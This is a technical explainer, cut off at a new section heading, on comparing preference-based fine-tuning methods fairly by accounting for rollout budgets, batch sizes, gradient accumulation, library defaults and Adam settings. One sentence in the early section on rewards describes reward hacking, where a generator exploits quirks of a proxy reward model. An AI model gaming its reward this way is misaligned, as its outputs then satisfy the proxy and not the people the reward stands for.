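# How to compare preference-based fine-tuning methods fairly: batch sizes, rollout budgets and gradient accumulation

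## How preference-based fine-tuning methods obtain their training samples

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a generative model. By then, a language model or image generator has learned from a large body of text or pictures to produce plausible outputs. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that people, or a program used in their place, rate its outputs more highly. Makers of chat assistants rely on it, and makers of image generators have followed. Liu, Shao and colleagues report in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models.

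Researchers regularly publish tables that rank the many preference-based fine-tuning methods they have proposed. These methods differ in their formulas and in how they obtain training samples. Some learn from a file of comparisons that other people collected earlier. Others generate every example themselves, often tens of thousands of them, and score each one.

### Preferences, rewards and trajectories

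Preference-based fine-tuning methods usually start from preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt, with the better one marked. The mark can come from a human annotator or, more cheaply, from another AI model. Many methods first use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons in which output A beats output B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

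Once trained, a reward model can score outputs that no annotator has seen. Each scoring is a reward call. The model is only a proxy for human preferences, and a generator trained too hard against it can learn to exploit its quirks. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) discusses this failure as reward hacking. Some rewards don't need a learned model. For example, a rule can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, and *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the file size of an image after JPEG compression as a reward.

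Language models and diffusion models both generate their output in steps. A language model picks a token (a word or a fragment of one), appends it to the text and picks the next. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) write in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* that this usually takes 20 to 50 steps. A trajectory, which many papers call a rollout, is one complete output together with the steps that produced it.

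Nearly every method needs the probability of an output under the model. This is easy to compute for text, by multiplying the token probabilities, but intractable for a diffusion image, because countless noise paths could have produced the same picture. Each denoising step, however, is a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts, so its probability has an exact formula. Black and colleagues therefore treated image generation as a chain of decisions with one reward at the end. Flow models, a newer class of image generator, normally involve no randomness after the initial noise. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent methods add noise during generation, which gives each step a probability too.

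### Offline pairs: training from a file

The simplest source of samples is a fixed dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), in its original form trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and generates no new samples during training. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the pairs to train a reward model, then uses the reward model to train both the generator and a value function, an auxiliary network that predicts how much reward to expect (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

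DPO gets rid of the reward model by algebra. RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference; a coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) set out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. In the solution, the reward of an output equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, the output's probability under the optimal model divided by its probability under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two outputs for the same prompt compete, the prompt term cancels. The generator's own probabilities can then take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss for one pair is

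$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid c)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid c)}\right)$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred output (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to output $y$ for that prompt; $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)$ is the same quantity for the reference. Logarithms are natural, and σ is the logistic function from above. Training minimises the average of this loss over the pairs.

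DPO runs with different β can't be compared by their loss values, because changing β changes the loss even when the model stays the same. For example, if the model in training gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −45, and the reference model gives them −42 and −44, the log-ratios are +2 and −1, and their difference is 3. With β = 0.1, this difference is multiplied down to 0.3, and since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.55. With β = 0.5, the same four log-probabilities give a loss of about 0.20. Both runs would have started at a loss of about 0.69, because the two models are identical when training begins and both log-ratios are zero.

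Diffusion-DPO applies the DPO loss to image generators. Lamba and colleagues report that its developers trained on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of more than 851,000 human preference pairs. Such datasets contain finished images but not the denoising steps that produced them, so the method adds fresh noise to a stored image and trains on the step that removes it.

The rollout budget is the total number of trajectories a method generates during training, so an offline run has a rollout budget of zero. It still requires computation, because both the model and the reference model have to process every pair. Someone also had to generate the outputs beforehand, perhaps with a quite different model. Liu and colleagues describe the choice between the current model's outputs and older or external ones as a trade-off between relevance and ease of collection.

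The pre-trained model can also generate a fixed training set itself. In the supervised baseline in *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023), the model generates a set of images once, a reward model scores them, and training uses that set throughout. This baseline therefore uses its whole rollout budget before the first weight update (one optimizer step).

### Online pairs: generate two, keep the verdict

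The DPO loss can be applied to samples generated during training. In online DPO, as Tan and colleagues formulate it, the current model generates two candidates for each prompt, a reward function picks the better one, and the model is trained on the pair with the DPO loss. The updated model then generates new candidates. Each cycle of generation and training is a sampling round.

Readers cannot tell from the name of a loss where the training samples came from. In their survey's table of methods, Raheja and Pochhi classify DPO as offline, along with several variants that change the formula or need only a good-or-bad label for each output. Later in the survey, they describe iterative DPO, which makes the algorithm online by alternating between generating pairs and training on them.

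D3PO, by Yang and colleagues, is a well-documented image version. They estimated that applying the DPO loss to all 20 denoising steps at once would take more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory, so they made each step a separate training example, which means one pair of images yields 20 examples. In the tests with automatic rewards, they ran 400 rounds of 80 images, or 32,000 images in total. To improve the match between images and prompts, they used human judges. In each of ten rounds, they generated two images for each of 4,000 prompts, for a total of 80,000 images and 40,000 comparisons. They call these rounds "epochs", which in offline training normally means passes through the stored data.

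Their reference model also changes during training. In the human-feedback experiments, the model from each round becomes the reference for the next, so β limits the drift within a round but not the total drift across rounds. A β value copied from an offline run, where the frozen reference lets β limit the total drift, would not have the same effect here.

### Policy gradients: weight each trajectory by its reward

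Policy-gradient methods use individually scored outputs rather than pairs. The generator, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, produces a trajectory, a reward function scores the final output, and training raises the probability of every step in that trajectory in proportion to the score. Black and colleagues applied this approach to diffusion models and called it denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

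Black and colleagues built two variants. The plain one allows only one weight update per sampling round, because its gradient formula holds only for samples from the current weights. The other allows several updates on the same images by multiplying each step's contribution by the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. This correction becomes inaccurate as the two sets of weights diverge, so they limit the ratio by clipping, a technique from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm for language models.

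A raw reward is an awkward weight. If every output for an easy prompt scores between 8 and 9, all of them receive a strong push upward, including the poor ones. PPO subtracts a baseline, the reward that the value function predicts, but this means training and storing a second network. Group relative policy optimization, GRPO, which Shao and colleagues presented in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces the prediction with an average. The model generates several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

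$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here $n$ is the group size, $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th output, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the $n$ rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which is the weight of output $i$ in the update. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

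Suppose a language model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If three of the four answers had been right, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the advantages.

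When all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains language models to reason with tools, adds a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Either way, the model learns nothing from the rewards in these groups. If a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, about 43 percent of its groups of eight will be all correct. A paper that reports only the trajectories used for training may therefore leave out many of those generated.

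A smaller group of methods falls outside this scheme because they need a differentiable reward. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, which backpropagate the reward model's gradient through the denoising steps. These methods also generate images, so their samples need counting.

### Branching part-way through a trajectory

A score given only at the end doesn't show which steps contributed to it. D3PO assumes that every step of the winning trajectory is better than the corresponding step of the losing one. After the first step, however, the two trajectories continue from different half-finished images, so a later step of the losing trajectory may have been good.

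Stepwise and branching methods create their alternatives partway through generation. The generator runs up to some step, stores the partial result (the opening lines of an answer, or a half-denoised image) and continues from it several times with different random draws. Because the branches are identical up to the split, any difference between their scores has to come from what happened afterward. A pair loss or a group advantage can then apply to the branches as it does to whole trajectories. Branches are harder to judge, however. Yang and colleagues asked their annotators only about final images, because people can hardly rank pictures that are still mostly noise. A branching method must therefore finish each branch before scoring it or use a scorer that works on partial images. Because branches share the work done before the split, counting finished outputs no longer measures how many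 network evaluations were run.

The images in a group commonly share their initial noise and diverge from the first step. Yang and colleagues generated seven images from the same initial noise for each prompt in their experiments on deformed and unsafe images. DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, also shares the initial noise within a group. Tan and colleagues found that such images have nearly the same layout and differ mainly in local detail, and that their rewards are closer together than with independent noise. Two papers may thus report the same group size and number of images even though one method gives the model much less to learn about composition. DGPO, the method Tan and colleagues propose, varies how much of the difference within a group comes from the initial noise and how much from the later steps.

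### What 1,000 training steps can mean

Suppose four runs each make 1,000 weight updates with an effective batch size of 32 outputs. The number of outputs each run generates ranges from 0 to 32,000.

| Run | Outputs behind one update | Outputs generated in 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 16 stored pairs | 0 |
| Online DPO | 16 prompts, 2 new outputs each | 32,000 |
| GRPO, new outputs for every update | 4 prompts, 8 new outputs each | 32,000 |
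| GRPO, four updates on the same outputs | 4 prompts, 8 outputs each, used four times | 8,000 |

A paper could report all four as "1,000 training steps". The gap widens if the paper counts sampling rounds as steps, because 1,000 rounds of the size Yang and colleagues used would produce 80,000 images.

Whether the gap is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to find out which loss is better, both methods should start from the same model and learn from the same outputs, with the same number of updates, so that only the loss differs. Online DPO and GRPO with a group size of two come close to this. When the two rewards differ, the GRPO advantages are always +1 and −1, regardless of the size of the difference, so both methods receive only the two outputs and which one had the higher reward. If one method then trains a better model under equal conditions, the cause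 is how its loss uses that information.

The other question is which complete recipe produces the better model from the same resources. The source of the samples is part of this comparison, so equalising it would defeat the purpose. A team that already owns a large preference dataset can fairly count it as an advantage that offline DPO generates no images. If the team would have to pay annotators to create the dataset, it has to include that expense. Resources may be measured in images, reward calls, human labels or GPU hours, and the choice of measure can change which recipe wins.

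Published comparisons often vary both the loss and the source of the training samples. Raheja and Pochhi cite findings that PPO outperforms DPO when the preference data lack diversity. They attribute this to coverage, since an offline method learns nothing about good outputs missing from its dataset, while an online method can find them by sampling. If that explanation holds, the result reflects the difference between old and new data and is little evidence about the DPO loss, which can also be used online. Fan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method penalises drift from the pre-trained model, so they added a similar penalty to the supervised baseline to make the comparison fairer. However, the baseline still learned from images generated once, while the reinforcement-learning method learned from new images throughout training, so the comparison still varied both the data and the loss.

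Black and colleagues plotted the reward each method reached against the number of reward calls, because they considered scoring the bottleneck in many applications. For the same number of reward calls, the DDPO variant with several updates per round earned slightly more reward than the variant with one. This does not show that the first variant has a better gradient formula, and Black and colleagues did not claim that it does. They attributed the difference to the larger number of optimization steps.

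## Batch size, gradient accumulation and the number of weight updates

Black and colleagues suggested that the number of optimization steps alone can raise a score with DDPO. If so, a comparison between methods has to control both the number of steps and the number of outputs used for each step. Both are easy to get wrong because many training scripts don't state either number. Users set how many outputs each GPU processes at a time, and the software combines that with other settings, some of them defaults the user may never have checked.

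### From micro-batch to weight update

For each output in a batch, a forward pass through the model computes the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights. The GPU has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, so its memory limits the micro-batch size, which is the number of outputs that go through the model together.

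Gradient accumulation gets around the limit. The program runs one micro-batch forward and backward, stores the gradient, frees the intermediate results and repeats this with the next micro-batch. After a set number of micro-batches, the optimizer changes the weights once, using the combined gradient. If several GPUs work in parallel, each on its own micro-batches, they also combine their gradients before the update. The effective batch size is therefore

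$$B = b \times a \times g$$

where $b$ is the micro-batch size on one device, $a$ is the number of micro-batches accumulated there and $g$ is the number of devices. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for the company's widely used Transformers library, gives the example of a micro-batch of 8 with four accumulation steps, which makes an effective batch of 32 on one device.

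For a loss that is an average over outputs, accumulation gives the same gradient as one large batch. Take $B$ outputs with losses $\ell_i$ and split them into $K = a \times g$ micro-batches of $b$ outputs each:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i \in k}\nabla \ell_i\right)$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of output $i$'s loss. Each output has a weight of $1/B$ on both sides because $K \times b = B$. The equality holds only if the micro-batches are the same size and no output's loss depends on which other outputs share its micro-batch. GRPO's advantages, for example, depend on the rest of the group, so the program has to compute them for the whole group before it splits the outputs into micro-batches.

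Following routine advice on saving memory can change $B$ by accident. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's library of preference-based and reinforcement-learning methods, suggests that users who run out of memory reduce the per-device batch size or increase the accumulation steps. Halving the per-device batch size halves $B$ unless the user also doubles the accumulation steps, and doubling the steps alone doubles $B$. Making both changes together keeps $B$ the same.

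### Equal batches on unequal memory

The formula is most useful when two methods need different amounts of memory. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) proposed MaPO, an offline method that trains image generators on preference pairs without a reference model, in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*. They compared MaPO with Diffusion-DPO, whose frozen reference model takes up additional GPU memory. In their fine-tuning of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, each GPU could hold 16 pairs with MaPO but only 4 with Diffusion-DPO.

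For their experiments on small datasets of 1,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues fixed the total batch at 64 on four GPUs and let the accumulation steps make up the difference:

- MaPO: 16 pairs × 1 accumulation step × 4 GPUs = 64 pairs
- Diffusion-DPO: 4 pairs × 4 accumulation steps × 4 GPUs = 64 pairs

Both methods then made 2,000 updates, each from 64 pairs, or 128 images. With one accumulation step for both, Diffusion-DPO would have had an effective batch of 16 pairs. Over 2,000 updates, it would have processed 32,000 pairs, counting repeats, compared with 128,000 for MaPO. If both had processed 128,000 pairs instead, Diffusion-DPO would have made 8,000 updates and MaPO 2,000. Either way, the methods would have trained differently because of their memory use.

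On a dataset whose preferred images all looked like cartoons, GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked MaPO's images over Diffusion-DPO's in more than 73 percent of comparisons. Batch size can't explain that gap, but the learning rate might, since Hong and colleagues chose it by looking at MaPO runs.

Two methods can make the same number of weight updates but use different amounts of time and memory. In a separate measurement with a micro-batch of 4 for both methods, MaPO took 14.5 percent less time than Diffusion-DPO for one pass through a million pairs, and its peak memory, excluding the model itself, was 17.5 percent lower. A team choosing a training recipe for a fixed number of GPU hours should count these savings in MaPO's favour, but a comparison of the two losses should report them separately.

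Hong and colleagues used an effective batch size of 2,048 for their large dataset, Pick-a-Pic v2, with 32 pairs per GPU, eight accumulation steps and eight GPUs. A laboratory with four smaller GPUs that fit 4 pairs each can reach the same effective batch size with 128 accumulation steps. Each update will take longer but use the same amount of data.

### What the software does when a setting is left blank

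AgileRL is an open-source library for reinforcement learning that also includes DPO. Its *Batch sizes and optimizer steps* defines the "mini-batch" as the number of trajectories that each GPU contributes to one weight update. Dividing the mini-batch by the micro-batch gives the number of gradient accumulation steps. Users can set the mini-batch themselves, and its default depends on the method. For GRPO, PPO and other methods that generate their own samples, the default equals the micro-batch, so every backward pass is followed by a weight update. For DPO and supervised fine-tuning, it equals the whole batch on that GPU, so each batch produces one update.

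AgileRL's worked example has two prompts with five answers each, or 10 trajectories, split evenly across two GPUs. With a micro-batch of 1, each GPU runs five backward passes. The GRPO default gives five weight updates, each using one trajectory from each GPU. Setting the mini-batch to 5 gives one update that uses all 10 trajectories. Setting it to 3 produces an error, because each GPU's five trajectories can't be divided evenly into groups of three.

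With the setting left at its default, GRPO in this library makes five weight updates per batch, while DPO makes one on a batch of the same size. After 1,000 batches, GRPO has made 5,000 updates and DPO has made 1,000. The last four GRPO updates in each round also use answers generated by slightly older weights.

The GRPO default also makes training depend on the hardware. On GPUs with enough memory for a micro-batch of 5, the unset mini-batch also becomes 5, so the five updates become one. The micro-batch is purely a memory setting, as AgileRL describes it, only if the user sets the mini-batch explicitly. Otherwise, two laboratories can run the same script, change only the micro-batch to suit their GPUs, and make different numbers of weight updates.

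Other libraries have a different default for the same method, so "GRPO with default settings" can mean one update per round of generated answers in one library and several in another. The *Advanced RL Documentation* for Unsloth, another fine-tuning library, lists a parameter for how many micro-batches to take from each round. By default, it equals the number of accumulation steps, so each round ends in one update. To get more updates, the user has to raise it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* does this in its settings for reproducing GSPO, a variant of GRPO, where four micro-batches per round and one accumulation step make four updates.

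Reinforcement-learning libraries can use the same term for different quantities. In AgileRL, the mini-batch size is the number of trajectories per GPU. verl's *Config Explanation* defines it as the total across all GPUs, although the micro-batch size is still per GPU. On four GPUs, a mini-batch size of 8 means 8 samples per update in verl and 32 in AgileRL, so copying the setting from one library to the other changes the batch size fourfold.

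### Denoising steps in the accumulation setting

For image generators, gradient accumulation also depends on the number of denoising steps, which is easy to put in the wrong place in the calculation. DDPO trains on each denoising step separately, so an image with 50 steps needs 50 backward passes. Hugging Face (2023) wrote a DDPO trainer for TRL that multiplies the user's accumulation setting by the number of denoising steps used in training. According to a comment in the code, gradients always accumulate across the steps, and the user's setting is meant to be the number of images.

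For example, a run on one GPU might generate 16 images per round with 50 denoising steps each, train on micro-batches of two images and set accumulation to 1. The 16 images form eight micro-batches, and each needs 50 backward passes, so a round has 400 backward passes. The trainer multiplies the accumulation setting by 50, so it updates the weights after every 50th pass. This gives eight updates per round, each based on all 50 denoising steps of two images.

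A trainer without that multiplication would make 400 updates in the same round, each based on a single denoising step of two images, and its configuration file would look identical. A reader can also make the opposite mistake if a log gives the internal accumulation count of 50. Multiplying 50 by the micro-batch of two gives an apparent effective batch of 100, although only two images contribute to the update. The trainer's own batch-size check excludes the denoising steps, so its result is two.

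The effective batch size should be counted in images and reported with the number of denoising steps trained per image. The trainer can be set to train on only a fraction of the steps. With half the steps, the example still has a batch of two images and eight updates per round, but each update averages 50 terms instead of 100.

Moving a DDPO run to smaller hardware requires a similar calculation. The instructions for ddpo-pytorch, an earlier public implementation (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms), recommend a batch size of 1 for a single small GPU, with proportionally more sampling batches and accumulation steps to compensate. Suppose the original run used eight GPUs with a batch size of four per GPU, two sampling batches per round and two accumulation steps. It generated 64 images per round and made one update from all of them. To match this on one GPU with a batch size of 1, the user has to raise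 both settings to 64. If the user raises only the number of sampling batches and leaves accumulation at two, the run still generates 64 images per round but makes 32 updates instead of one.

### Averages over unequal micro-batches

Text creates a difficulty for gradient accumulation that images don't, because answers differ in length. Many language-model losses are averages over tokens, so averaging the losses of several micro-batches can give a different result from one large batch. Suppose one micro-batch contains 10 tokens with a total loss of 20 and another contains 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. Their mean losses are 2.0 and 1.0, which average to 1.5. In a single large batch, the mean loss would be 110 divided by 100 tokens, or 1.1.

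The gradient has the same error. Averaging the two means gives each token in the small micro-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the large one a weight of 1/180, so a token in the small micro-batch counts nine times as much. The size of the error depends on which answers are grouped into the same micro-batch.

The training program in Hugging Face's Transformers library had this error until October 2024. Developers had assumed that a batch of 8 with four accumulation steps was exactly equivalent to a batch of 32. On 15 October, *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), an announcement from the makers of Unsloth, described the error as a universal problem in gradient accumulation that also affects training on several GPUs. The next day, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) credited the initial report to a user called bnjmn_marie and acknowledged that losses differed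 between runs with and without accumulation. Two weeks later, *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) traced the mismatch to the unequal lengths of the outputs.

Transformers now adds up the token losses and divides by the number of items in the whole accumulated batch, as Hugging Face documents. In the example, it divides the summed loss of each micro-batch by 100, and the resulting contributions of 0.2 and 0.9 add up to 1.1. Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* later corrected the divisor, which was too high for models that predict each token from the ones before it.

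The effect of the accumulation error depends on the loss. DPO adds up the log-probabilities within each answer and produces one loss per pair, so micro-batches with equal numbers of pairs average correctly however long the answers are. Supervised fine-tuning, a common baseline, usually averages over tokens, so its micro-batches average correctly only if they contain equal numbers of tokens. A comparison that used accumulation for both methods before the fix could therefore have weighted tokens incorrectly in the baseline while weighting DPO's pairs correctly.

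The effect of gradient accumulation on GRPO depends on how the loss is averaged. The original formula averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, so every answer has equal weight and splitting the batch into equal-sized micro-batches does not distort the average. Variants that average over all tokens need the token count of the entire batch. TRL builds on the Transformers training program but lets users choose GRPO's averaging rule through the `loss_type` setting, which is set to `grpo` in the GSPO configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Two TRL runs labelled GRPO may therefore weight long and short answers differently, so a paper should report `loss_type` along with the batch size.

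### Adam and the number of updates

Accumulation can look harmless even when it changes the number of updates, since the model processes the same outputs either way. With Adam, the usual optimizer for these models, it matters a great deal. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

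$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $t$ is the update number, $\theta_t$ is the weight, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the influence of old gradients fades from each average. They are unrelated to the β in the DPO loss.

If a weight's gradient is 0.01 at every update, $m$ and the square root of $v$ both settle at 0.01, so their ratio is 1 and each update moves the weight by $\eta$. A steady gradient of 10 gives the same movement, because the size of the gradient cancels. As AgileRL explains, one update from ten averaged micro-batches therefore moves the weights about as far as one ordinary update, not as far as ten. Adding the ten gradients without dividing wouldn't increase the movement, since Adam would cancel the larger size. With a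 learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the five updates in AgileRL's example can move a weight by $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but the single update moves it by only $10^{-6}$.

That fivefold difference assumes that all the gradients agree. Suppose one trajectory's gradient for some weight has a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$. The average over $B$ independent trajectories has the same mean, but its standard deviation is $s/\sqrt{B}$. The squared average $v$ then settles near $\mu^2 + s^2/B$, and the typical progress per update in the useful direction is about

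$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + s^2/B}}$$

With little noise, the progress per update is close to $\eta$ for any batch size, so five small updates go five times as far as one large one. When noise dominates, it is close to $\eta\mu\sqrt{B}/s$. An update from a fifth of the data then makes about 45 percent of the progress, and five of them go only about 2.2 times as far. AgileRL warns that this setting alone can make runs on identical data differ by an order of magnitude in how far the model moves. That is possible with ten or more updates and consistent gradients, but the difference will be smaller when rewards are noisy, as they often are with only a handful of answers.

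The same calculation shows why changing the batch size calls for a new learning rate. If one run uses four times the batch size of another on the same total data, it makes a quarter as many updates. To move the weights the same distance, it needs four times the learning rate when noise is negligible and twice when noise dominates. The second case is the origin of the common rule of thumb that Adam's learning rate should be multiplied by the square root of the factor by which the batch size changes.

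### The small-batch study and its rule for β2

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found that the square-root rule raises the learning rate too much as batch size grows. Between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, the rule would multiply the learning rate by 32, but a factor of about 3 worked better. They trained a small model with 30 million active parameters on 600 million tokens of web text, using batch sizes of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096. They tried four optimizers, including Adam and plain gradient descent, and searched jointly over the learning rate and the decay rates for each batch size, so that each had its own tuned settings. Every optimizer did best at the smallest batch size.

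They also found that $\beta_2$ has to change. A decay rate works per update, so its meaning in terms of data depends on the batch size. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, an old gradient's contribution to $v$ falls by half in about 13.5 updates. At a batch of 16 this is about 216 training sequences, but at a batch of 1 it is only 13 or 14, and the estimate of the typical gradient size rests on very little data. Marek and colleagues recommend keeping this half-life constant in tokens. When the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$, the new decay rate is

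$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

When the batch size drops from 16 to 1, a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 becomes $0.95^{1/16}$, or about 0.997. The half-life is then about 216 updates of one sequence each, which covers the same amount of data as before. The usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9 worked well at every batch size.

This adjustment can change a conclusion. Lechao Xiao had tuned the learning rate but left $\beta_2$ at 0.95, and reported that batches of 16 and 32 performed worse than batches of 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment with $\beta_2$ scaled by their formula, the small batches performed as well as the large ones, so the earlier gap came from using a $\beta_2$ that suited large batches.

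The evidence from larger models is less clear. With 1.3 billion parameters, Adam at a batch size of 1 outperformed a standard configuration at a batch size of 512, but the standard configuration used published defaults because tuning it at that model size would have taken too much compute. With 124 million parameters, where each optimizer's learning rate was tuned, the two batch sizes performed equally well. A small batch can therefore match a large one, but the evidence that it is better comes mainly from the smallest model.

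Marek and colleagues also advise against gradient accumulation in most cases. They recommend the smallest batch that makes full use of the hardware, except when training runs on several devices with separate copies of the model and communication between the copies is the bottleneck. This advice is meant to improve efficiency, and applying it to each method separately would make a comparison unfair. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, it would have left MaPO at 64 pairs per update and Diffusion-DPO at 16. Lowering MaPO's micro-batch to 4 would be fairer, because both methods would then use 16 pairs per update without accumulation.

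Most of these results come from pretraining and may not apply to preference-based fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues suggest that small batches do well because pretraining stops far from convergence, while the gradient is still strong compared with its noise. Preference-based fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and often has only one noisy score for a whole answer, so its gradient may be much weaker relative to the noise. Marek and colleagues ran one fine-tuning experiment, which trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Adam remained usable with a batch size of 1 and the scaled $\beta_2$, but this was supervised learning, with a target for every token.

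The half-life rule also requires a choice of unit. In Marek and colleagues' main experiment, every sequence had 512 tokens, so counting tokens and counting sequences were equivalent. In GRPO, answers vary in length and can grow during training. A diffusion image has no tokens, so a researcher could count either images or denoising steps. Until someone tests the rule on preference data, it is safer to use the $\beta_2$ it gives as a starting point and try several learning rates at each batch size. Small batches may make that search easier, since in pretraining badly chosen settings did much less harm with small batches than with large ones.

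### A batch of 2,048 and a batch of 8

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* contains an extreme case of unequal batches. The paper proposes an addition to existing offline methods that updates the reference model during training and gives more weight to the early denoising steps. Its experiments add this to Diffusion-DPO, to DSPO, another offline method, and to Diffusion-KTO, which learns from separate images marked good or bad. Each method kept the training recipe of its original publication, apart from a longer run for Diffusion-KTO. For the older image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the settings were:

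| | Diffusion-DPO and DSPO | Diffusion-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-batch per GPU | 4 | 2 |
| Accumulation steps | 128 | 1 |
| GPUs | 4 | 4 |
| Effective batch size | 2,048 | 8 |
| Weight updates | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Training items processed | 2,048,000 | 400,000 |

Diffusion-KTO made 50 times as many weight updates as Diffusion-DPO, using about a fifth as many training items. The difference in the number of images may be even larger, because each Diffusion-DPO item is a pair of images.

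The learning rates are hard to reconstruct. The main text gives $2.048 \times 10^{-8}$, but the appendix multiplies a base rate of $10^{-8}$ by the total batch size. For a batch of 2,048, that gives $2.048 \times 10^{-5}$, which is a thousand times higher. If the appendix is right and the multiplication also applied to Diffusion-KTO, that method trained at $8 \times 10^{-8}$, 1/256 of the rate used for the others. Under the square-root rule, the rates would have differed by a factor of 16, and Marek and colleagues' measurements suggest a smaller factor.

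Settings measured in updates also need converting. The new method replaces its reference model every 32, 64 or 128 updates at the large batch size, used for Diffusion-DPO and DSPO, and every 4,096 updates at the small one, used for Diffusion-KTO. These intervals are between 3 and 13 percent of the run for Diffusion-DPO and DSPO and about 8 percent for Diffusion-KTO. An interval of 128 updates for Diffusion-KTO would have replaced the reference model after every 1,024 training items, compared with at least 65,536 at the large batch size.

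Most of the paper's discussion compares each method with and without the addition, and the unequal batch sizes between methods matter little for that comparison. The score is the percentage of images that beat the original generator's on prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2, averaged over five automatic judges. The addition raised it from 69.4 to 78.8 for Diffusion-DPO, from 74.2 to 75.3 for Diffusion-KTO and from 76.9 to 77.5 for DSPO. Each method used the same batch size and number of updates with and without the addition, so these can't account for the gains.

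The results table also marks the best and second-best scores across all the methods, but the experiment can't support that ranking. Diffusion-KTO's 74.2 is below DSPO's 76.9, but the two differ in loss, batch size, number of updates and perhaps learning rate. The Diffusion-KTO model that its original developers released scored 76.5, higher than the retrained version even with the addition, which shows how much the training run can matter. To rank the losses, the experimenters would have had to train Diffusion-KTO with a batch of 2,048 or the other two with a batch of 8, and choose a suitable learning rate for each.

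## Counting the rollout budget when methods sample differently

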